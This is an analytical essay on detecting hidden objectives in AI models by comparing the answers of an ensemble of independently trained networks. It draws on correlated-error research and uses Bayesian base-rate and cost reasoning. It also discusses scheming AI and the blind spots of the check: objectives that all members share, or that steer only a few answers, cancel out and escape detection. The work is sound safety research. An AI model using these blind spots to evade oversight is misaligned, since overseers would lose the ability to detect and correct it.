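For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students write 27 programs from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

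Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs. They compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, these rates imply that about 127 of the million inputs would have defeated two or more programs. The actual number was 1,255. The test statistic was

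z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of inputs that defeated at least two programs, n is the number of tests and P is the probability of such an input under independence. It came to 100.51, when anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 1% level. Two inputs defeated eight programs at once.

The dependence between two programs could be strong. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one joint failure.

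About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student remembered only one of the two cases.

Voting still reduced failures, from about 700 inputs per million for a single program to about 40 per million for the majority of a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one input per million.

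Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They said Knight and Leveson had used casual classroom methods and too few acceptance tests, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

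In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also found no evidence that UCLA's six-program experiment had tested whether programs fail independently. Counting identical faults doesn't test this, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification also prescribed much of the design, which left the programs little room to differ. Researchers in a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, including one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

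Knight and Leveson seem to have had the stronger case, although they claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem. Nobody in the exchange produced data showing that separately written programs fail independently. Such data may be impossible to produce for the most reliable systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

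### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together without any contact between their authors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this by supposing that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer writes a program that fails on input x. Two programmers who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

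P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to networks. Suppose that 90% of questions are easy, and each member gets 5% of them wrong. The other 10% are hard, and each member gets 55% of those wrong. The overall error rate is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10%

and two members are both wrong on

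0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

of the questions, which is over three times the 1% that independence predicts. For ten members the difference is enormous. They are all wrong on about one question in 4,000, compared with one in ten billion under independence.

Voting can increase errors on the hard questions, where the majority of three members is wrong 57% of the time, slightly more often than a single member. Eckhardt and Lee therefore gave a condition for when several versions are better than one.

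The correlation r between two members' errors summarises this overlap. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members are wrong on exactly the same questions. When both have the error rate e,

r = (share both get wrong − e²) / (e − e²)

In the example, r is (0.0325 − 0.01) / (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.25, even though the members share only the difficulty of the questions.

Language models also fail on some of the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong in *MMLU-Pro*, a test with over 12,000 multiple-choice questions. The answer key could be wrong for some of these, which would produce the same pattern.

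### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used models' published answers from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
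| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33% | 12.7% |
| Actual agreement when both were wrong | 60% | 42.3% |

More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In the paper's regression, two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, rising to about 74% if each were one standard deviation more accurate. The effect was about five percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Sharing a developer added two to seven points, and sharing a base architecture added about eight on Hugging Face, where data on architecture was available.

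Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An investigator who counted them as two members might be counting one model twice.

This measure uses only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. It also treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. If most people who misread a question would choose option B, two unrelated models may both choose B. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate how much agreement to expect on each question.

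Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in a different way. Two very accurate models agree often because both are usually right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the models being compared.

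The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. To calculate chance agreement, Goel and colleagues assume that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would then agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

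Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. CAPA, which measures agreement beyond what accuracy alone would explain, rose with accuracy on both question sets. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder.

That doesn't rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation for some of the similarity. CAPA's baseline treats all questions as equally hard, so members whose only similarity is that they find the same questions hard still get a positive score. In the two-class example, with yes/no questions and no probabilities, the score would be 0.25.

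### Newer models

More recent studies mostly confirm that errors overlap, but the amount varies widely. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models as judges that pick the better of two responses. Their main group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, and the average error correlation was 0.21. The average was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers. These three were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

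On the same test, the average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. The small models were right only about two thirds of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%, so many of their errors were probably close to random. Adding small models like these would make an ensemble more varied, but would also produce a lot of disagreement unrelated to a hidden goal.

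Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 current models on two sets of questions. The correlations were slightly higher for models from the same family.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure for forecasting, which is closer to the Predictor's task. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But if a forecast's error is its distance from what happened, even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points. A high correlation between the models' errors therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they share a bias.

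By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reported a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. A correlation measured for one group of models and one kind of question may therefore not hold for other models or questions.

### Networks trained on the same data

Most of these models came from different developers, who use different data and methods. Members of an ensemble share both, so their errors may overlap more. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two image classifiers with different architectures but the same training data made more similar errors than two with the same architecture but very different data. The paper suggests that the data contain shortcuts that any sufficiently flexible network will learn. If so, varying the members'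 data would make them more independent than varying their architectures.

In a small direct comparison by Hossain and colleagues, two judges trained from the same language model with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. The two judges started from the same pretrained network, so they were less independent than networks trained from scratch.

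The retraining experiments allow a better comparison because their networks were trained from scratch. Every question that only one of two networks gets wrong counts towards churn, so if both have error rate e, the share of questions that both get wrong is at least e − churn/2. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had an error rate of 6.0% and a churn of 5.7%, so two of them were both wrong on at least 3.15% of the images. If their errors were independent, that share would be 0.36%. The correlation between their errors was therefore at least 0.49.

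The same calculation gives at least 0.58 for their ImageNet networks and between 0.32 and 0.43 for the other three datasets. Mislabelled test images may have raised these figures, but networks trained with the same procedure still appear to share many errors, including on datasets where they often disagree.

### The effective number of members

Suppose an investigator wants to estimate the correct answer by averaging the answers of M members. Each member's error has the variance σ², and every pair of errors has the correlation r. The variance of the average is

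σ² × [1 + (M − 1)r] / M

With independent members it would be σ²/M. The effective number of members is the number of independent members whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = M / [1 + (M − 1)r]

Ten members with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as about 1.8 independent members (10/5.5), and a hundred provide as much as 1.98. However many members there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 2.

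| Systems | Members | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson's programs | 27 | 0.018 | 18 |
| Hossain and colleagues' main group of judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from different developers | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Chen's 15 models, mixed questions | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Chen's 15 models, harder questions | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 networks, same procedure | 10 | at least 0.49 | at most 1.8 |
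| ImageNet networks, same procedure | 10 | at least 0.58 | at most 1.6 |

The formula uses the correlation between errors, and measuring that requires some questions with known answers. Correlation between answers is a different quantity. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five language models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. That figure is based on variation in the models' votes, which also reflects real differences between the packages. Five models that were always right would vote identically, so this method would count them as one.

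Even a correctly calculated effective number is a poor guide to rare joint failures. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs were equivalent to about 18 independent ones for averaging, but inputs on which two or more programs failed were ten times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. When individual failures are very rare, a tiny correlation is enough to make joint failures many times more common.

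Chen proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the members fail together. For example, three members could all be right on one quarter of the questions, with a different pair wrong on each of the other three quarters. Each member is then wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as independence predicts, but all three are never wrong together. If every right and wrong answer is reversed, the errors of each pair still have zero correlation, but all three members are wrong together on a quarter of the questions.

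Chen found a milder version of this problem in real data. On one set of mathematics questions, all 67 models got the same 5.2% wrong, while a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The estimate rests on only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Fewer false alarms, but shared objectives escape

An alarm depends on how far one member is from the others, which is a different problem from averaging. If the investigator subtracts the average answer of the other members from the suspect's answer, the variance of the difference is

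σ² × (1 − r) × [1 + 1/(M − 1)]

Correlation reduces this variance, because errors that all members share cancel out. With r = 0.5, the variance is half what it would be with independent errors, and a deviant that shifts its answers by a given amount has a *z* about 1.4 times as large. The effective number of members falls as correlation rises, so it would be a misleading measure of detection power.

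The same effect appears in churn. For yes/no questions and two members with the error rate e,

churn = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

If both members are wrong 10% of the time, churn is 18% when their errors are independent and 9% when r = 0.5. Shared harmless errors therefore reduce false alarms at a given threshold. An investigator who has measured churn and the between-run spread by retraining shouldn't adjust for shared errors again, because those measurements already exclude them.

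This benefit assumes that the members' errors overlap about equally. If some members share errors that the rest do not, the check may single out the wrong member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. That model must have disagreed with the majority on at least 6.2% of the questions, so it might have looked deviant by its dissent score alone, even though it was right more often than the majority when they differed.

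Hossain and colleagues show that the effective number can also rise, making judges look more independent, when their majority decisions become less reliable. They reversed the reference labels on questions where a group of judges with a shared bias already supported the answer opposite to the new label, so nearly all the majority decisions on those questions became wrong. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number implied by it rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

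The check would miss a shared objective that shifted every member's answers equally, however large the ensemble, because the shift would cancel out along with the harmless errors. Adding members reduces the risk only from objectives that arise separately in each run.

An investigator can't use the correlations in the table to estimate how likely a shared objective is, because they describe ordinary mistakes. Networks might share most of their mistakes about photographs and still acquire hidden objectives independently, or share few mistakes and still tend to acquire the same hidden objective. Measuring the correlation between networks' hidden objectives would require many training runs and a reliable way to recognise such objectives, and no experiment has had both.

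## What an alarm and what agreement imply by Bayes' rule

Detection power and the false-alarm rate describe how the check behaves when someone already knows whether a member is deviant. An investigator knows only whether the alarm sounded, and wants the probability of a hidden objective given that. Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.

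### Alarms and silence

Suppose developers name one network in advance as the suspect, one training run in a hundred produces a hidden objective, and the check has a detection power of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 50/10, or 5, so it raises the odds of a hidden objective from 1/99 to 5/99, a probability of 4.8%. Agreement has a likelihood ratio of 50/90, which lowers the probability from 1% to 0.56%.

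Counting the networks gives the same answer. Of 10,000 suspect networks, 100 have a hidden objective, and 50 of these set off the alarm. Another 990 of the 9,900 ordinary networks also set it off, so only 50 of the 1,040 alarms are correct.

If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the ordinary networks cause about 10 alarms instead of 990, and the probability of a hidden objective after an alarm rises to 83%. The probability after no alarm hardly changes, at 0.50%, because the check still misses half the networks with a hidden objective. For the absence of an alarm to cut the odds of a hidden objective tenfold, the check would need a power of at least 90%.

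The powers calculated earlier for a realistic ensemble are less encouraging. With ten members, unlimited questions and a deviant two spreads above the rest, power was 54% for a named suspect at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An alarm would raise the probability that the suspect has a hidden objective from a 1% base rate to 9.8%. If the investigator has no suspect, the relevant probability is that at least one of the ten has a hidden objective, which starts at 9.6%. Power for a single unnamed deviant was only 15%, so an alarm raises that probability to about 24% and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 8.6%. The 24% applies to the ensemble as a whole, and the member that set off the alarm is less likely than that to be a deviant because the deviant may be a different member.

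### The lesson from intrusion detection

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge an alarm, which is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out its consequences for software that watches a computer network for intrusions. His example is a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

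| Detection power | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Losing almost a third of the detection power lowers the probability that an alarm is correct by eight percentage points, whereas a hundredfold increase in false alarms makes the alarm nearly useless. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn quickly to ignore such an alarm.

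He distinguished detectors that look for known attacks from anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual. Comparing networks' answers is a form of anomaly detection. The anomaly detectors in the studies he reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed. But they might catch an attack nobody has seen before, and an investigator looking for a hidden goal also needs to catch something new.

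The analogy fails partly because Axelsson's officer faces 100,000 groups of records every day, while developers might compare ten networks once. The developers could examine every alarm, even if most are false.

The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring for a network than for a log record. In Axelsson's scenario, a record that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless whatever the detector's quality, because intrusions are so rare. A detector with 70% power would still miss about 0.6 intrusions a day. Developers may copy a single network and have it answer millions of questions, so a remaining risk of 0.56% for that network matters much more than the same risk for one log record.

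A hidden objective is also a lasting property of a network, while an intrusion is an event. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* gives a closer analogy because its unit of analysis is the user. Few users are hackers, so a single signal may not raise the probability that a user is a hacker above one half, and the paper analyses "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals. An investigator could also wait for a second or third alarm about the same network. How much evidence those alarms would add depends on why ordinary networks set off the alarm.

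### The part of the risk that comparison can't reduce

The calculations so far leave out shared objectives. Suppose an ensemble has a 0.5% chance that all members share a hidden objective, a 5% chance that some member has an idiosyncratic one, and a 94.5% chance of neither. (The chance of both is small enough to ignore.) The check raises no alarm 30% of the time when there is an idiosyncratic objective and 90% of the time when there is a shared one. The 90% is the same as with no hidden objective, because a shift common to all members cancels out.

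| | Before | After silence | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared objective | 0.5% | 0.52% | 0.38% |
| Idiosyncratic objective | 5% | 1.72% | 26.9% |
| Neither | 94.5% | 97.8% | 72.7% |

If the check raises no alarm, the total risk falls from 5.5% to about 2.2%. The probability of a shared objective rises slightly, because the lack of an alarm is evidence against an idiosyncratic objective but not against a shared one. Even if the check caught every idiosyncratic objective, the risk after no alarm would be 0.005/(0.005 + 0.945), or 0.53%. Adding members or questions can't lower that figure, because the check can't distinguish a shared objective from no hidden objective and so leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

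The floor depends entirely on the 0.5%, which is only an assumption. If that assumed figure were 3%, the risk would be more than 3% even with perfect detection of idiosyncratic objectives.

### When unanimity is too good to be true

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, showed that under some conditions a long run of unanimous evidence can lower confidence in the conclusion it supports. Their example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is right 70% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, half of them in each country, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

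| Positive results in a row | Chance the pot is British, if no makers add the element | Chance if 1% of pots contain added element |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 62% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 51% |

An ordinary British pot gives ten positive results in a row only 2.8% of the time, while a pot with the added element does so 35% of the time. As the run lengthens, the added element becomes the better explanation, and its presence gives no information about where the pot was made.

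Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. They use error rates from an experiment with witnesses and assume that 1% of line-ups are badly biased towards the suspect. The probability of guilt then peaks at 94% after three unanimous witnesses, and by their formula it falls to about 52% after thirteen. They also discuss the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted a defendant whom all of them found guilty. With a 1% chance of biased proceedings, their model gives a 59% probability of guilt after a unanimous guilty verdict and 79% if one judge dissents. They add that the exact figures are unlikely to be right because the judges would have talked to one another.

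The effect needs a common fault that produces unanimity much more often than the ordinary process does. The hidden-goal check doesn't meet that condition, because in the example above it gives no alarm 87% of the time overall. The absence of an alarm therefore can't multiply the probability of any explanation by more than 1/0.87, or 1.15. Even if a shared objective guaranteed that there would be no alarm, its probability would rise only from 0.5% to 0.57%.

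If ten ordinary members with a churn of 10% err independently, they agree on all of 20 questions at most about 1.2% of the time. Suppose the prior probability is 0.5% for a shared objective that dictates every answer, and 2% for a harmless mix-up, such as someone loading the same network ten times. After complete agreement, the probability of the shared objective is about 14% and that of the mix-up about 54%, so the investigator should look for copied files first.

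However, a shared objective might steer only a few important answers rather than dictate all of them. The members would then disagree about the rest as usual, and the ensemble would look normal. So although unanimity can be a warning sign, ordinary disagreement is no evidence that a shared objective is absent.

Gunn and colleagues also describe a case in which confidence recovers because the faulty measurements still depend a little on the truth, so enough of them will eventually reveal it. Training more networks on the same data may not provide such evidence if the data cause the fault. Training networks on different data might, but they would also disagree more often for innocent reasons.

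#### Repeated alarms about one network

If an investigator tests a suspect network five times with new questions, and each test is independent, with 50% power and a 10% false-alarm rate, five alarms raise the probability of a hidden goal from a base rate of 1% to 97%. But a network that missed an important theory or went wrong in training will probably stand out every time, so its false alarms would not be independent.

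Suppose 2% of ordinary networks have a harmless fault that always sets off the alarm, and the others set it off just often enough to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10%. A deviant still has a 50% chance of setting it off in each test. The probability of a hidden objective is then 4.8% after one alarm, 8.7% after two and 1.6% after five. It is lower after five because a deviant would set off all five alarms only about 3% of the time, while a faulty network always would, so a faulty network is much more likely.

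The answer changes again if half of all deviants set off the alarm every time and the other half never do. The probability after five alarms is then 20%, and further tests barely change it. An investigator would have to know how consistently a deviant disagrees with the other networks, and nobody has measured that for a hidden objective that arose naturally.

### What clean runs say about the base rate

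Developers could try to measure the base rate by training many networks and examining each one. If the base rate is *p*, the chance that none of *n* independent runs produces a hidden goal is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they find no hidden goals, setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest base rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

| Verified clean runs, with no hidden objective found | The base rate could still be as high as |
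|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 3 million | 1 in a million |

A few hundred runs are affordable for small networks, but even ten runs of a leading language model would be extremely expensive and would still not rule out a base rate of one in four.

These bounds require someone to verify that each run is clean, and agreement with other runs doesn't verify that. If a check detects only a fraction *d* of hidden objectives, the bound applies to *p* × *d* rather than to the base rate *p*. If *d* is 50%, 59 passing runs bound *p* at about 10% instead of 5%. If *d* is 15%, the power calculated for an unnamed deviant among ten, they bound it at 33%. Comparing runs has no power to detect objectives they share, so no number of passing runs gives a bound for those. Developers would also need to know *d* for natural hidden objectives, and experiments with planted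 ones don't measure it.

The runs may also not be independent. If a hidden objective comes from the data, all the runs on one dataset may have it, or none may. A thousand clean runs would then be good evidence about that dataset but weak evidence about the next.

Verifying that a member is clean would be especially valuable against a shared objective. A shared objective is one that all members hold, so one verified clean member would rule it out. That member would also be a trustworthy reference, because an objective common to the other nine would show up as disagreement with it. Verification would probably involve looking inside the network. Reese and colleagues, who reviewed the TrojAI programme, consider detecting even planted backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem.

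### Where the base rate could come from

Axelsson called the probabilities in his own example subjective. He suggested improving them by measuring how often intrusions occur, or by deducing the probabilities from a model of intruders and detectors. He added that the model would also need observations to set its parameters. Both methods could in principle be used for hidden objectives, and both have the same difficulty.

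#### Observed frequency

The experiments described earlier don't provide an observed base rate. Measuring one would take less computing power on small networks than on large ones, but the rate might change with scale. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that it could change in opposite directions for different designs. They cite evidence that current AI systems become more prone to misalignment and deception with more computing power. The Scientist AI's training has a single optimal solution, so they expect more computing power to bring it closer to the correct answers and make it safer. If they are right, risk estimates based on clean runs of small conventional models would be too low for large ones, while estimates based on clean runs of small Predictors would be too high for large ones.

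#### The optimistic argument

The theoretical case for a low base rate is Bengio and colleagues' 2026 bound on dangerous Predictors. They don't estimate the base rate, and they don't intend the 10^−20,000 in their mental-health example as an estimate of it.

They say that sampled runs can refute a claim of rarity but can't certify it without either a structural argument for why dangerous Predictors are rare or carefully calibrated sampling from Predictors with similar training loss. They mention methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level, which might be adapted to count Predictors at each level of loss.

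They also suggest a way to test whether training favours dangerous Predictors. Researchers would choose a measurable stand-in for dangerousness, then compare Predictors with similar loss. If the gradients (which training uses to change the weights) or other information available to training indicated which Predictors had the stand-in property, training might favour them by accident. If this information did not indicate which Predictors had the property, that would support the optimistic view, at least for that stand-in.

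The bound leaves out one possible source of a shared objective. The theorem defines danger relative to the correct Bayesian answers, which depend on the prior and the dataset. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone might engineer either of these so that the correct answers themselves steer people towards harm. Every well-trained Predictor would then give those same answers, and none would count as dangerous under the theorem's definition. Their safety argument assumes a neutral prior and dataset, so an optimist who accepts the theorem still needs to estimate this risk separately.

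#### The pessimistic argument

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives a subjective probability of about 25% that a model would perform well in training largely as part of a strategy for gaining power later. The estimate is for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. Its developers would train it first on large amounts of data and then with human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks. Such training rewards the pursuit of goals, which the Predictor's training should not, so 25% is too high a prior for a Predictor that works as intended. The estimate is more relevant if developers apply the check to conventional AI agents. For those agents, it may even be too low as a base rate for hidden objectives in general because, as Carlsmith notes, models can have dangerous goals without scheming in this sense.

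One argument for taking scheming seriously is that many goals would lead a model to perform well in training for strategic reasons, so there may be more schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well. Critics reply that similar counting would predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on new data, which generally doesn't happen. Defenders answer that this prediction was reasonable before anyone knew how training behaves, and that people still know little about whether it tends to produce schemers.

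The optimistic argument also relies on counting possible networks. Its premise is that very few networks with a given loss are dangerous, while the pessimistic premise is that many networks with high scores are schemers. Neither count is enough to establish how likely training is to produce a dangerous network, because training doesn't select all networks with equal probability. Bengio and colleagues include a factor for the effect of training in their bound, but they can't calculate it. The critics' objection therefore applies to both arguments, though it weakens the optimistic one less because the bound includes the unknown factor explicitly.

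#### How far the conclusions move

With a power of 50%, the same alarm supports very different conclusions under different base rates.

| Base rate | After an alarm, 10% false-alarm rate | After an alarm, 0.1% false-alarm rate | After silence, 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 99.4% | 15.6% |
| 5% | 20.8% | 96.3% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 83% | 0.56% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 33% | 0.06% |
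| 1 in a million | 5 in a million | 0.05% | 0.6 in a million |

Someone who starts with a 25% probability of a hidden goal will still consider one more likely after no alarm than someone who starts at 1% will after an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate. The check can't settle their disagreement unless false alarms are very rare.

Verified clean runs would change the estimates more. Suppose the pessimist holds the 25% estimate about as firmly as if one of four earlier runs had produced a hidden objective, and the optimist holds the 1% estimate as if one of a hundred had. Adding ten clean runs to these imaginary ones would lower the pessimist's estimate to 1/14, or 7%, and the optimist's to 0.9%. After 299 clean runs, the estimates would be 0.33% and 0.25%. Someone with firmer views would need more runs to change their estimate as much.

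A base rate of 10^−20,000 would in practice stay negligible after any alarm, since no alarm has a likelihood ratio anywhere near 10^20,000. Nobody should hold such a prior unless they are equally sure of the argument behind it. Gunn and colleagues make a similar point about software that tests whether a number is prime. Each round of a common test accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to 4^−64. But a random memory error can make the program accept every number, and they put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10^−13 over a month. After 21 rounds, the risk from the test itself is already smaller than that, so further rounds barely reduce the total risk.

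The chance that a safety argument is wrong also sets a minimum for the base rate. If an optimist thinks the argument that hidden goals are rare has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the base rate would then be 25%, the overall base rate is at least 0.25%. An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 0.25% to 56%, mostly by making it more likely that the argument is wrong.

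The pessimistic base rate of 25% is also ambiguous. It might mean that each run independently has a one-in-four chance of producing a hidden objective. An ensemble of ten would then have a 94% chance of containing at least one member with a hidden objective, and about an 8% chance that half or more of its members have one, which would undermine any comparison with the majority. Or it might mean there is a one-in-four chance that this kind of training always produces the same hidden objective. Comparing the ten members would then leave the probability of a hidden objective at 25% whatever the result, while verifying that a single member is clean would reduce it to zero.

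## Where to set the threshold for an investigation

In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, an alarm raises the probability of a hidden objective to 4.8%. Whether developers should investigate at that probability also depends on how much an investigation costs and how much harm it could prevent.

### The cost rule

Let P be the probability of a hidden objective after the comparison, C the cost of an investigation, and B the loss that an investigation would avert if there is a hidden objective. The developers pay C whatever they find, and they avert B with probability P. An investigation is therefore worthwhile when

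P × B > C, or P > C / B

B is smaller than the full loss because an investigation can fail. If a hidden objective would cause $200 million of damage and investigators would find it half the time, B is $100 million. If an investigation costs $2 million, the threshold is 2%. An investigation is therefore justified after an alarm, which raises the probability of a hidden objective to 4.8%, but not after agreement, which lowers it to 0.56%.

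If B is $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the developers should investigate even if the networks agree. If B is $20 million, it rises to 10%, and they shouldn't investigate even after an alarm. In both cases the comparison can't change the decision, so the developers have no reason to pay for it.

The rule also determines the cutoff for a score. By Bayes' rule, P exceeds C/B when

likelihood ratio > [C / (B − C)] × [(1 − base rate) / base rate]

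The cutoffs below are for a suspect named in advance, when the developers already know the average and spread of ordinary scores. They assume normally distributed scores, the 2% threshold, and a deviant that scores two between-run spreads above ordinary networks.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Cutoff, in spreads above the ordinary average | False-alarm rate | Detection power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
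| 5% | 0.39 | 0.53 | 30% | 93% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.35 | 8.8% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2.51 | 0.6% | 31% |

There is no special reason to use the conventional false-alarm rate of 5% here, or the criterion that Chauvin and colleagues use for detecting changes in commercial models, which minimises the sum of the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed changes. That criterion would put the cutoff in this example at one spread, where both rates are 16%. The cost rule gives the same cutoff only if C/B equals the base rate, so with a base rate of 1%, B would have to be 100 times C.

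### Fifty reviews a day

For a catastrophic loss, B may be so large that the rule recommends investigating almost everything. The limit is then the number of people available to investigate. This matters most when an ensemble answers live questions and each suspicious answer needs a human review. If the ensemble answers 10,000 questions a day and the staff can review 50 answers, the false-alarm rate can't be much above

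50 / 10,000 = 0.5%

Even then, if false alarms arise independently and average 50 a day, there will be more than 50 on about 46% of days. Lowering the average to 40, a rate of 0.4%, would keep the number at or below 50 on about 95% of days.

Most reviews would still find nothing. If a hidden objective steers ten answers a day and the check flags half of them, about 5 of every 55 alarms are real.

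### Four triggers

Developers could choose among several rules for when to raise an alarm. The table assumes ten ordinary members, 10% churn and 10,000 questions a day.

| Trigger | False alarms a day | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any member dissents | 1,800 to 5,000 | Shifts too small to change a yes/no answer |
| One member's gap from the rest exceeds a cutoff that ordinary ensembles pass on 0.5% of questions | 50 | Small shifts spread over many questions |
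| The same gap, counted only in the harmful direction | 25 | Steering that exaggerates risks |
| A member's accumulated score passes a limit | 0.1 in all, for one test of each member at a 1% false-alarm rate | Steering on very few questions |

A threshold that triggers an investigation on any dissent is far too sensitive at ordinary churn rates. Churn would have to be below about 0.3% to keep alarms within 50 a day.

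Developers can control the false alarm rate by measuring the cutoff on ordinary runs. They give several ordinary ensembles a large set of typical questions, record the largest gap on each question between one member's log-odds and the median of the others, and set the cutoff at the level that 0.5% of the gaps exceed. Thousands of questions are enough to measure this level for a single live answer. But each training run supplies only one value for a member's overall dissent score, so estimating a 0.5% tail directly would take at least 200 runs.

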